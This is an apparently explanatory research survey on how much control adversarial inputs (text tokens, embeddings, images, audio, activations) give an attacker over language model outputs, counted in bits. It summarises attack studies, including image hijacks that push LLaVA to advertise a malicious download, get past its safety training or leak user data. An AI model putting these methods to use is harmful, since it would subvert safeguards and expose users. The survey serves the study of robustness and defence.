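# How much control over a model's output an attacker gains from text, embedding, image, audio and activation inputs

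## What does it mean to control a model's output, and how are an attacker's choices counted?

A language model takes an input and continues it with text, repeatedly computing how probable each possible next fragment is and adding one. Anyone who can alter part of the input, for example by editing a web page that the model will summarise or a picture that a user will upload, can influence the output. Researchers call a deliberate alteration like this an adversarial attack. How much an attacker can achieve depends on how much of the input they can change and how strongly the output responds to each change. Many current models accept pictures and sound as well as text, and a single picture contains hundreds of thousands of separately adjustable values, while a sentence contains perhaps twenty words.

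Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, gave a small language model a prompt that began "A simple math problem" and changed the 1,024 numbers that represented the word "A" inside the model. The model then produced a 40-token poem (a token is a word or part of a word). When Fort instead replaced input tokens in a smaller model, it took about eight replacements to force one chosen output token. The difference could mean that text is a safer kind of input, or only that eight tokens give an attacker less choice than 1,024 numbers do. Deciding between these explanations requires a way to count an attacker's choices, which first requires knowing where each kind of input enters the model.

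### From input to output

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its position in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Fort did most of the experiments on Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The Pythia models have a vocabulary of 50,304 entries. The embedding layer then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, an embedding is a list of 512 numbers. Larger models use longer embeddings. In Meta's Llama models, they range from 2,048 numbers at one billion parameters to 16,384 at 405 billion.

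The row of embeddings passes through the remaining layers in order. Each layer turns a row of vectors into a new row of the same size, and a step called self-attention moves information between the vectors. All of these vectors, including the embeddings, are activations. At the end, the model turns the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities. Most of the experiments use greedy decoding, in which the program takes the most probable token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

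Fort writes f_before for the embedding layer and f_after for everything that follows it. An ordinary run on a token sequence S computes the scores

z = f_after(f_before(S)),

and an attack on the embeddings adds a vector of changes P in the middle:

z′ = f_after(f_before(S) + P).

A text attacker chooses S and can only place one of 50,304 fixed vectors at each position, while an attacker who sets P can move the vector anywhere. Fort calls setting P an activation attack, although all the detailed experiments changed the vectors right after the embedding layer.

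Image and audio inputs don't pass through the vocabulary. In LLaVA, an early open model for images and text, an image encoder converts a picture X into features g(X), and a matrix W converts those into vectors H = W · g(X) of the same length as word embeddings (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). These vectors join the embedded text in the sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that the later Qwen2.5-VL also puts the vectors for image patches into the context "like the embedding of any other token". These vectors don't have to match any entry in the vocabulary.

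Newer systems keep this design and compress more. MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model that handles live video and speech, cuts an image into slices, encodes each slice as 1,024 vectors and compresses these to 64. Its audio encoder produces 50 vectors per second of sound, which a further step reduces to 10. The model then places the image and audio vectors in one sequence with the text (Cui, Xu and colleagues, *MiniCPM-o 4.5*, 2026). Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of image features into one vector. It also adds image features directly to the activations of the language model's first three layers (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), so an image affects the model through those layers as well as through the embedding layer.

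The input channels are text tokens, embeddings, images, audio and internal activations. A degree of freedom is one quantity in a channel that the attacker can adjust independently of the others, such as one token, one colour value of a pixel or one coordinate of a vector.

### Access, budgets and what counts as success

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show whether slightly raising each input value would make the desired output more likely. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and must learn from repeated queries or build the attack on another model and hope it transfers. Black-box studies are more common. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 works on models that take several kinds of input; 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box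 access, and the rest are in between or mixed. Worst-case measurements still come mostly from white-box work, because an attacker without gradients may fail where one with gradients would succeed.

Most attacks on images and sound also have to go unnoticed, so a perturbation budget limits how much the input can change. If δ is the list of changes to the input, the attacker must keep ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p determines how the size of the change is measured. With p = ∞, the usual choice for images, ε caps the largest change to any single value. With p = 0, it caps the number of values that change. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a 0.64-second sound that stops a speech recogniser from transcribing what follows. They capped its amplitude at 0.02 to keep it quieter than typical speech. Fort set no such limit on P, which doesn't need to be hidden because users never see embeddings.

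Attackers also differ in what they want from the output. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) trained images against LLaVA for several purposes and defined success separately for each. Making the model print one particular sentence advertising a malicious download requires exact control, so only a word-for-word match counted. Getting the model past its safety training requires behavioural control, so a reply counted if it made a reasonable effort at the harmful request, whatever words it used. Some goals mix the two. To leak a user's data, for example, the model had to print a correctly formed e-mail command containing the user's own words.

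*GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), gives a formal definition of control that covers both the exact and behavioural kinds. It applies a function, the readout, to whatever the model generates. The readout may return a label such as toxic or non-toxic, a formality score, or the length of the reply. The reachable set is every readout value that some permitted input can produce. For exact control, the readout is the text itself, and the attacker needs one specific sequence of tokens. For behavioural control, an enormous number of different texts have the right label, and any of them is enough.

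### What an output costs in bits

Forty tokens of output are not always equally hard to dictate. If a prompt quotes the first half of a famous line, the model will supply the second half with no attacker present. Surprisal captures this. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to an output: a token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability one in a thousand has about 10. For a sequence of tokens t₁ to t_N the surprisals add up,

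H = Σ −log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

and Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, use this sum, up to the base of the logarithm, as the information content of a text from the model's point of view. It is the number of bits that an attacker has to supply to force that text.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) give the best argument for counting in bits instead of tokens in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. For each of many texts, they searched for a single vector that made an unmodified model reproduce the text when placed at the start of the input. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens of book text but only 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The vectors reduced total surprisal by similar amounts, about 4,870 bits for the books and 4,540 for the random words. The vector therefore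 supplied roughly the same amount of information in both cases, and the model's knowledge of English supplied the rest of the book text.

By the same arithmetic, controlling a model's behaviour can take far fewer bits than dictating its exact words. Forcing it to output 40 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes about 625 bits if the model assigns every token equal probability. Getting a kind of reply that the model would give once in a thousand attempts anyway takes about 10 bits, because we add the probabilities of all the acceptable wordings before taking the logarithm.

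The usual test of exact control can overstate how much an attacker has. Experimenters usually check each predicted token with the correct earlier tokens supplied, a practice known as teacher forcing. This is fast and suits gradient methods, but in real use the model has only its own earlier output to build on, so one wrong token can make all the later ones wrong. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors for Llama-3.1-8B that scored 99.1% under teacher forcing reproduced only 0.4% of the tokens in free generation, because the few errors were almost all at the first two positions. A vector with a perfect score under teacher forcing also works in free generation, because the model's own choice at every step is the correct token. Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthened the target one token at a time, continuing only when every token was correct. By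 this stricter test a single vector still produced 1,438 tokens on average, which means that most of the capacity Kuratov and colleagues reported is real. Fort's scoring also supplies the correct earlier tokens, so a partial success there does not imply that free generation would produce as much correct text.

### Counting the attacker's choices

If an attacker makes n independent choices with m options each, there are mⁿ possible inputs, and specifying one takes n × log₂ m bits. These are the channel's nominal bits. Under greedy decoding, each input leads to one output, so an attacker with B nominal bits can produce at most 2^B different outputs, however sensitive the model is to its input.

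| Input channel | Degrees of freedom | Settings of each | Nominal bits | Equivalent in text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text token, vocabulary of 50,304 | 1 | 50,304 | 15.6 | 1 |
| One embedding of 512 numbers, 16 bits each | 512 | 65,536 | 8,192 | about 525 |
| One second of audio at 16 kHz, amplitude up to 0.02 of full scale | 16,000 | 1,311 | about 166,000 | about 10,600 |
| One 336×336 colour image, each value shifted by up to 8/255 | 338,688 | 17 | about 1.38 million | about 88,600 |

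The first two rows describe the smallest Pythia model. Its deeper activations have the same width as its embeddings, so each has the same count as an embedding. The audio row uses the sampling rate and amplitude limit from Raina and colleagues and assumes 16-bit samples, which leaves 655 steps on either side of zero.

The image size is that of LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder takes images of 336×336 pixels (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). Each pixel has three colour values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255, which is common in research on image classifiers, lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight steps or leave it unchanged. That gives 17 settings, or about 4.1 bits, per value. (Values near 0 or 255 have fewer settings, which the count ignores.) Without a budget, each value would have 256 settings, or 8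 bits, so a limit that keeps the change hard to see removes only about half of the attacker's nominal bits.

The attacker's constraints differ between rows. The picture and the sound have to stay inconspicuous, while the embedding may take any value and the text token may be nonsense in its context. The rows also cover different amounts of input. LLaVA-1.5 turns one picture into 576 vectors, according to *Script* (2025), so the picture fills as many places in the sequence as about a page of text. Per place, the picture has about 2,400 nominal bits, fewer than the free embedding but about 150 times as many as a text token.

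### Why the count overstates the attacker's power

Nominal bits count everything the attacker may set, whether or not the model responds to it. In the last row, a faint change to one picture has enough nominal bits to specify about 88,600 tokens, the length of a novel. The usable bits, which are the ones that can change the output, are much fewer for several reasons.

Encoders discard part of what they receive. Audio encoders commonly begin by turning the waveform into a log-mel spectrogram, which records how much energy each band of frequencies holds over short stretches of time. This step discards the exact alignment of the waves, so two recordings that differ only in such details are the same input to the language model. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a typical sequence of further steps, which thin out the spectrogram in time and later merge neighbouring audio vectors. The attacker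 is limited by which vectors the encoder can produce from a permissible sound or picture, not by the small number of vectors itself. MiniCPM-o 4.5, for example, keeps only ten vectors per second of sound, but at 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, they can hold about 655,000 bits, four times the nominal count for the audio.

Bailey and colleagues describe attempts that ran into this limit. Earlier researchers had tried to make an image whose vectors lay close to those of a chosen text prompt, but could not get them close enough to affect the model's behaviour. Bailey and colleagues also failed at this in informal trials. They succeeded by optimising the image for the output they wanted instead of for particular vectors. The loss of information in an encoder is therefore weak protection. It reduces the number of different outcomes an attacker can choose from, but a harmful one may still be among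 them. Jain and colleagues point out that encoders also inherit weaknesses from their earlier training, so small changes designed to fool an ordinary image classifier can mislead them too.

Numerical precision also goes unused. An embedding may be stored in 16-bit numbers, but the model need not respond to the last few bits of each, and Fort expects that it does not. Each Llama-3.1-8B embedding has 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits, or 65,536 nominal bits, and the best vectors that Kuratov and colleagues found supplied about 4,870, a little over 7%. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that models can store 3.51 bits per parameter during training, and higher numerical precision raised this only to 3.83. That result is only suggestive here, because it concerns weights and not inputs. Tarasov and colleagues provide more direct evidence of redundancy. They found that vectors which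 reproduce the same text equally well can lie far apart and point in almost unrelated directions. If many settings lead to the same output, the bits that distinguish those settings give the attacker no extra control.

Finally, an input that produces the attacker's chosen output may exist even if no one can find it. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) draws this distinction using control theory. It calls an output reachable with k tokens if some prompt of at most k tokens makes the model produce it. Finding such a prompt proves that the output is reachable, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is unreachable, since a better search might succeed. The problem is acute for text because there are so many possible prompts. A 50,304-entry vocabulary allows about 4 × 10³⁷ sequences of eight tokens, and Fort's method, which settles one position at a time by trying every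 entry there, examines about 400,000 of them. Fort's search needed eight input tokens to control one output token, but the true minimum may be lower.

Searching continuous inputs is easier because gradients apply to them directly, but it is not trivial. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) reports vectors that recover nearly any chosen sentence when added to a model's activations, but lists the difficulty of finding them among its limitations. Tarasov and colleagues show that the search method alone can make a large difference. With SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, their basic procedure fitted 335 tokens on average into one vector. Restricting the search to a learned subspace of 256 dimensions raised this to 957, with the same model and the same number of nominal bits in the vector.

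A measured attack therefore gives a lower bound on the number of usable bits, and the nominal count gives an upper bound. Researchers run experiments on every channel to find where the usable number lies between these bounds. For a single embedding of Llama-3.1-8B, the search by Kuratov and colleagues narrowed the range to between 4,870 and 65,536 bits.

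## Why would more free input dimensions give an attacker more control?

Counting an attacker's choices does not explain why many tiny changes add up to a large effect on the output. Researchers worked out the reason by studying image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. They are older and much smaller than current multimodal models, but they output a single label, which makes the effect of each extra input dimension easy to calculate and measure.

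### The linear case

The simplest classifier multiplies each of n input values by a fixed weight and adds up the results, together with a constant b:

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

If the classifier chooses "cat" for a positive score and "dog" for a negative one, the attacker has to push the score across zero. Adding changes δ to the picture shifts the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. All the contributions then have the same sign, and the score shifts by

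ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A 224×224-pixel picture, a common size for classifiers, has 150,528 colour values. Suppose every weight has size 0.001 and an attacker changes each value by ε, set to 1/255 of the full colour range. Each change shifts the score by about 0.000004, but together they shift it by 0.59 if they all push in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.0015, which is smaller by a factor of √n, or 388. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise but fail against a much fainter perturbation chosen by an attacker.

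Now suppose the attacker may change only k of the n values, and call this set V. Only the weights in V count, so the largest shift under an ℓ∞ budget is ε times the sum of their sizes. With an ℓ2 budget, which caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the best attack makes each change proportional to its weight, and the shift is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights in V. Hölder's inequality gives the general rule. For an ℓp budget, the largest shift is

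ε‖w_V‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and w_V is the list of weights in V. Mathematicians call the q-norm the dual of the p-norm. For p = ∞ it has q = 1, and for p = 2 it has q = 2. The attack succeeds if the shift is at least as large as the original score, so the smallest sufficient budget is |w·x + b| / ‖w_V‖_q.

This still depends on which values are in V. If V is a random set, the sum of |wᵢ|^q over V is on average k/n times the sum over all n values. Taking the q-th root gives

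‖w_V‖_q ≈ (k/n)^(1/q) ‖w‖_q,

which is a close approximation when V contains many weights of similar size. Taking dimensions away from the attacker thus has the same effect as cutting the budget, and success depends on the single quantity

ε(dim V / dim X)^(1/q),

where dim V = k is the number of dimensions the attacker controls and dim X = n is the number the model receives. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, derived this law and tested it on neural networks.

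An attacker who can change only a random tenth of the dimensions needs ten times the budget under the ℓ∞ norm, where the factor is 0.1, and about 3.2 times the budget under ℓ2, where the factor is √0.1, or 0.316. The loss is smaller under ℓ2 because an attacker with fewer values to change can change each of them more within the same total, while ℓ∞ caps each value separately. Under an ℓ1 budget, which caps the sum of the changes, the formula predicts no loss, because the best attack changes only the value with the largest weight. But a random V may not contain that value, and Godfrey and colleagues state the formula only for p greater than 1.

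### Tests on neural networks

A neural network's scores may be close to linear over the small region that a budget allows, in which case the gradient at the original picture takes the place of w. Godfrey and colleagues checked this on three networks: a small one for MNIST (handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels), a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 (colour pictures in ten classes, 32×32 pixels) and a ResNet50 for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes, 224×224 pixels). For each picture, they randomly chose a new set of values that the attack could change, then ran 16 steps of projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly follows the gradient and pulls the perturbation back inside the budget whenever it goes over.

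The curves of success rate against budget had nearly the same shape for each number of free dimensions and differed only in their position along the budget axis. After rescaling the budget by dim V / dim X for ℓ∞, or by the square root of that ratio for ℓ2, the curves almost coincided on all three datasets. On MNIST, the ℓ2 result also held for randomly oriented subspaces, in which each free direction mixes many pixels. The ℓ1 results fitted less well. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success under ℓ1 fell at the largest budgets, which suggests that the search was failing there.

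Success dropped sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. The other 90% still help, since by the same law losing them raises the necessary budget tenfold under ℓ∞. But an undefended classifier usually fails at a small fraction of the budgets that researchers test, so the attacker can lose most of the dimensions and still have enough budget to succeed. Fooling a network trained to resist attacks takes a larger budget, so success should drop after the attacker loses fewer dimensions.

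*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) had already proved a matching law for ℓ2. It showed that the smallest successful perturbation within a random subspace V of the input space X is about √(dim X / dim V) times as long as the smallest unrestricted one. With 1% of the dimensions, it is about ten times as long, which may still be too faint to notice in a complex picture. With a single random direction, it is about √n times as long, which is the factor of 388 from the example above. For nonlinear classifiers, the proof requires the boundary between two classes to be nearly flat around the picture. The maximum curvature allowed shrinks in proportion to dim V / dim X, so the guarantee covers fewer networks as the attacker's share of the dimensions gets smaller.

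### Random and well-chosen dimensions

Both laws describe random subspaces, and an attacker who can choose the subspace does better. In the linear case, the attacker would keep the values with the largest weights. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) proves a more general version, in which success depends on how much of the gradient lies inside the subspace. If the part inside has a fraction α of the gradient's length, an attack on a nearly linear classifier needs about 1/α times the unrestricted budget. A random subspace of k dimensions gives α ≈ √(k/n), which matches the ℓ2 law. With 388 random directions out of 150,528, α is about 0.05 and the attacker needs about twenty times the unrestricted budget, whereas a single direction that captured half of the gradient's length would require only twice the unrestricted budget.

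For a single picture, the best direction is the gradient, but a few directions can work for many pictures at once. Dohmatob and colleagues calculated the directions along which the gradients of 1,000 examples varied most. In every model they tried, one direction stood out. When they perturbed other examples along it, the share that changed class rose quickly with the budget. The models were small, including a network that told the digits 0 and 8 apart, so the experiment confirms the theory but doesn't show how strong the effect is in large networks.

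Changing random dimensions can be enough if the attacker is allowed a large enough perturbation. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, a black-box attack that changed as few as 1,665 random coordinates of an ImageNet picture and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time. That is about 1.1% of the dimensions, and the ℓ2 law predicts that an attack limited to them needs a perturbation roughly 9.5 times as long as the smallest possible one. A defence that only reduces the number of free dimensions thus forces the attacker to use a larger perturbation, but the increase is much smaller if the attacker can choose which dimensions remain.

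### How much output one perturbation can specify

Choosing one label out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, so ordinary attacks on classifiers don't show much about how much a perturbation can control. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, made the task harder by adding the same perturbation to many pictures and requiring each picture to receive its own randomly chosen label. The attack on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet followed the gradient of the average error over all the pictures. After 200 steps, it succeeded on every picture in batches of up to about 160. With larger batches it controlled more pictures in total, but probably by concentrating on the easy ones.

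There are 1,000¹⁶⁰ possible lists of labels for 160 pictures. If the attack works for every list, P must carry at least log₂(1,000¹⁶⁰), or about 1,600, usable bits, which is about one bit of output for every 94 of its 150,528 adjustable values. The perturbations were well above the usual 8/255 limit, so the experiment does not show that an inconspicuous change could do the same.

Fort used the result to estimate how many regions of confident classification surround a typical picture. If the regions around different pictures are arranged independently, a single perturbation that gives each of n pictures its own chosen label will exist only if there are about 1,000ⁿ regions within range, or 10³⁰⁰ for 100 pictures. The independence assumption is crude, but even a much smaller number would rule out defending a network by training it on correctly labelled examples from every region.

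The experiment also varied the number of dimensions the attacker controlled while keeping the network the same. Fort reduced the pictures to a lower resolution, added a perturbation of that size and enlarged the sum to 224×224 pixels before classification. With more pixels, the attack could control more pictures, but the number seemed to grow only with the logarithm of the resolution. Doubling the resolution quadruples the free dimensions, so the number of pictures would also have quadrupled if control were proportional to dimension. The trend was read from a plot by eye, and a better search might have found more control at high resolution. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that each input dimension gives an attacker a fixed number of output bits in image classifiers.

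### The dimension-mismatch hypothesis

In the first version of *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) proposed that adversarial attacks in general exist because the attacker controls many more input dimensions than the output has. An ImageNet classifier, for example, turns 150,528 input values into one of 1,000 labels. When there are far more dimensions than classes, the regions belonging to different classes can all border on one another, so a short step from almost any picture leads into any class, but most pairs of regions cannot touch when there are more classes than dimensions. Language models can be used to test both cases, because the experimenter can lengthen the output until it is larger than the input. Fort found that the controllable output grew in proportion to the controlled input.

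An attacker who controls n bits of the input can choose among at most 2^n outputs. The disputed part of the hypothesis is that surplus input dimensions cause the vulnerability. If they do, a model with a larger input should be easier to attack.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) argues that more input dimensions need not give an attacker more control. In the linear formula, the attacker's shift grows with the number of pixels, but so does the original score w·x, so the ratio between them stays the same. Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, first at 28×28 pixels and then on the same digits enlarged to 200×200, which has 51 times as many dimensions. They added a little noise to both sets. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling them on 99% of the digits took an average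 change of about 0.16 per pixel in each case. The extra pixels did not help the attacker because they added no new information for the classifier to use.

This is compatible with the subspace law, which describes how attackers on the same model differ according to the fraction of its input they control. For an attacker who controls the whole picture, that fraction is one both before and after the enlargement.

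The result is different for real pictures, which do gain information with resolution. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the larger versions contained real detail. They trained 192 networks on three collections of pictures, using four architectures, each with no defence and with three different ones. Even for the most robust network at each size, the mean squared error (the average squared change per colour value) needed for attacks to succeed 90% of the time fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 between the smallest and largest sizes. The typical change in a value therefore became 2.4 to 4.7 times smaller. But the total ℓ2 length of the perturbations grew, because the largest pictures have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest.

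In the same study, forcing one particular class instead of any wrong class raised the required mean squared error by a factor of about 3.5 to 3.8 on average at the smallest size, and by 2.3 to 3.9 at the largest. This fits the counting argument, because choosing among 10 to 30 classes adds only three to five bits.

Concentration of measure is one proposed reason why dimension should matter. In many high-dimensional spaces, any region with a fair share of the volume lies close to almost every point. Several theorems use this to show that every classifier must have adversarial examples, but they assume that the pictures in a class are spread fairly evenly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the space each class fills and found the opposite. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the volume of a box around a class was about e^(−0.8n) at 32×32 pixels and e^(−2.9n)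 at 96×96. With such values, one of the best-known theorems gave a lower bound below zero on the probability of an attack, which is uninformative. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that concentration probably does not explain practical attacks by itself.

Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that the boundary between classes tilts until it runs close to the data. If natural pictures hardly vary along some direction u, replacing the weights w with w + ku, for a large number k, leaves their scores almost unchanged but increases the norm of the weights, which shrinks the smallest successful perturbation. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) showed this on handwritten 3s and 7s. As k grew, fainter and fainter perturbations along u turned one digit into the other, while accuracy on ordinary digits stayed the same. The input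 and output dimensions never changed, so the mismatch between them cannot determine how vulnerable a model is. It gives the attacker more directions in which to perturb the input, but the size of a successful perturbation depends on the weights that training produces. Tanay and Griffin found that penalising large weights during training made linear classifiers harder to fool.

Training may produce such weights because networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right class but are too faint for people to see. Ilyas and colleagues proposed this in 2019, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes their proposal. In the linear formula, these features are small weights on many values, and each weight improves accuracy a little but also adds to the attacker's total shift. This accounts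 for both results on picture size, because enlarging a digit adds no faint patterns while real detail adds many. It also fits the finding of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues that resolution mattered most in the collection whose classes were ten AI image generators, where a classifier has to rely on weak traces in the pictures.

Predictive features cannot be the whole explanation, though. Fort trained one network on CIFAR-10 with its real labels and another with shuffled labels. The second was easier to attack, even though no feature of the pictures predicts a shuffled label. Averaging the outputs of several independently trained networks reduced the number of pictures that one perturbation could control. The input and output dimensions were the same in both comparisons.

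Salvatore and colleagues keep the idea that dimension is responsible but apply it to something other than the input. For each class, they consider the set of all inputs that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident. They then measured how many directions the samples spread into, using the eigenvalues λ of their covariance:

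d = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

The formula returns d if the samples vary equally in d directions and not at all in the others. It gave about 3,060 out of 3,072 dimensions for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of one class. A region that fills nearly every dimension lies close to every picture, so a small perturbation can enter it.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, all with the same 3,072 inputs and ten classes, accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255 ranged from zero to above 70%. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its class regions had, down to about 250 for the most robust, and robust ImageNet networks followed the same pattern. This is a correlation, and the measurement method may produce part of it. Sampling stops as soon as the network is confident, so in a fragile network the samples are still almost pure noise, which by construction spreads into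 nearly all dimensions. A direct test would be to train a network only for lower-dimensional class regions and see whether it became harder to attack. None of the 18 networks was trained this way.

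## How many output tokens can an attacker dictate through embeddings?

Embeddings are well suited to measuring how much output a given amount of input controls, because the attacker can set every number freely and use gradients to find effective values. This gives the attacker close to the most control possible from one input position.

### The attack multiplier

Fort gave a model a context of random tokens and chose t random tokens as the target continuation. The attack could add any numbers to the embeddings of the first a context tokens, and in most trials it covered the whole context. An optimiser adjusted these numbers for 300 steps to make the target more probable. The score was the share of target tokens that the model ranked first when given the correct earlier target tokens. The targets were random, so the model could not guess them, and practically every correct token came from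 the attack.

The trials covered target lengths from 1 to more than 1,000 tokens. Short targets almost always succeeded and long ones mostly failed. Fort fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and read off t_max, the length at which the average share of correct tokens falls to one half. For Pythia-1.4B, t_max was 124 with one controlled embedding, 262 with two, 511 with four and 910 with eight. This is close to proportional growth, which Fort writes as

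t_max = κa.

The constant κ is the attack multiplier, the number of output tokens per controlled embedding.

A simple count links κ to the size of the embedding. An embedding of d numbers with p bits each has dp nominal bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of V entries takes log₂ V bits, so picking κ tokens takes κ log₂ V. If the attacker needs χ input bits for each output bit, then χκ log₂ V = dp, and

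κ = dp / (χ log₂ V).

Fort calls χ the attack resistance. Pythia-1.4B has embeddings of 2,048 numbers, each with 16 bits, and log₂ 50,304 is about 15.6. With κ = 128.4,

χ = (2,048 × 16) / (128.4 × 15.6) ≈ 16.

A coordinate has 16 bits and a token has 15.6, so χ is also roughly the number of coordinates the attacker needs for each output token. In one demonstration, changing 25 of an embedding's 1,024 coordinates made a model complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle". If the model ignores the last few bits of each coordinate, the true p is below 16 and χ is proportionally lower.

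Fort reports two values of κ for Pythia-1.4B. Trials that varied the numbers of embeddings and simultaneous targets gave 119.0 ± 2.9. Adding trials in which the attacker controlled only part of an embedding gave 128.4 ± 3.7, the value in the table below. Using the lower value would raise χ only slightly, from 16.3 to 17.6.

| Model | Numbers per embedding (d) | Attack multiplier κ | Attack resistance χ |
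|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Fort first published these measurements in December 2023, and all the models are small by current standards. Within the Pythia family, χ stays between 15 and 25 while the parameter count grows fortyfold. If χ were exactly constant, κ would be proportional to the width d, and κ does rise from 24 to 128 as d grows from 512 to 2,048.

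The fit is loose, however. Pythia-2.8B has wider embeddings than Pythia-1.4B but a lower κ. Three of the models have the same width and nearly the same number of parameters, yet their κ ranges from 43 to 128, so something besides width, probably training, can change κ by a factor of three. For Microsoft's Phi-1, it is doubtful that the number of controlled tokens is even proportional to a, because one embedding controlled 32 tokens and four controlled 205, more than six times as many.

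### Partial embeddings, several targets and distance

If control depends on the number of free dimensions, then giving the attacker fewer coordinates should have the same effect as demanding more output. Fort tested this with an extended law,

t_max = κfa/n,

where f is the fraction of coordinates that the attacker may change, chosen at random, and n is the number of different contexts in which the same perturbation must produce a different target. With one embedding of Pythia-1.4B, t_max per target was 71 for two targets, 34 for four and 17 for eight. The total therefore stayed between 134 and 141 tokens. Trials with a half, a quarter and an eighth of the coordinates also fell near the predicted line.

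Each additional embedding coordinate gave about as much control as the previous one, whereas in Fort's experiments on image classifiers the number of controllable pictures seemed to grow only with the logarithm of the resolution. Enlarging a low-resolution perturbation adds pixels that a classifier may hardly respond to, but every coordinate of an embedding is a direct input to a language model.

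In a real attack, the attacked embedding would usually be some distance from the output it is meant to control. Fort tested the effect of distance on Pythia-70M by putting random tokens between the attacked embedding and the target. The multiplier stayed near 24 for up to about 100 random tokens, then fell with the logarithm of the distance to about 8 at 2,000 tokens, which nearly fills the model's context.

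Tarasov and colleagues found no such loss with ordinary text in between. They placed 128 to 1,024 tokens of a book after the attacking vector and measured how many tokens the vector could still dictate after that passage. SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 353 to 364 tokens at every distance, compared with 335 with no text in between. The larger model may explain part of the difference, but a long document around an attack does not necessarily weaken it.

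### What half-correct means

At t_max only half of the output tokens are correct, so κ doesn't measure how many tokens an attacker can control perfectly. When an attacker uses one embedding of Pythia-1.4B to target 128 random tokens, about 64 of them are correct on average. These carry about 1,000 bits, so if only correct tokens count, the attacker uses 33 nominal input bits per output bit instead of 16. The 50% threshold is arbitrary, as Fort acknowledges, and a stricter one would lower κ for every model.

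Kuratov and colleagues used a much stricter threshold of 99% of tokens correct and let the search run for up to 5,000 steps. At this threshold, their limits for Llama-3.1-8B were 1,568 tokens of book text and 792 of random words. The model may have seen the books during training, so they repeated the test on fan fiction published after October 2024. The limit was again 1,568 tokens, which rules out memorisation of the books as the main explanation.

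Each model had a roughly fixed capacity in bits. A single vector could make the model reproduce a text if the text's total surprisal was below this capacity. With higher-surprisal texts, the vector removed roughly that many bits of surprisal and left the rest. The Llama models had about the same capacity for books and random words, while the Pythia models had somewhat more for random words.

Tarasov and colleagues saw the same dependence at the level of single tokens. When they added tokens to the target one by one, the optimiser needed more steps for tokens with higher surprisal (lower probability) under the unmodified model. The rank correlation between surprisal and number of steps was between 0.44 and 0.59 in four models, and positive for every text they tried.

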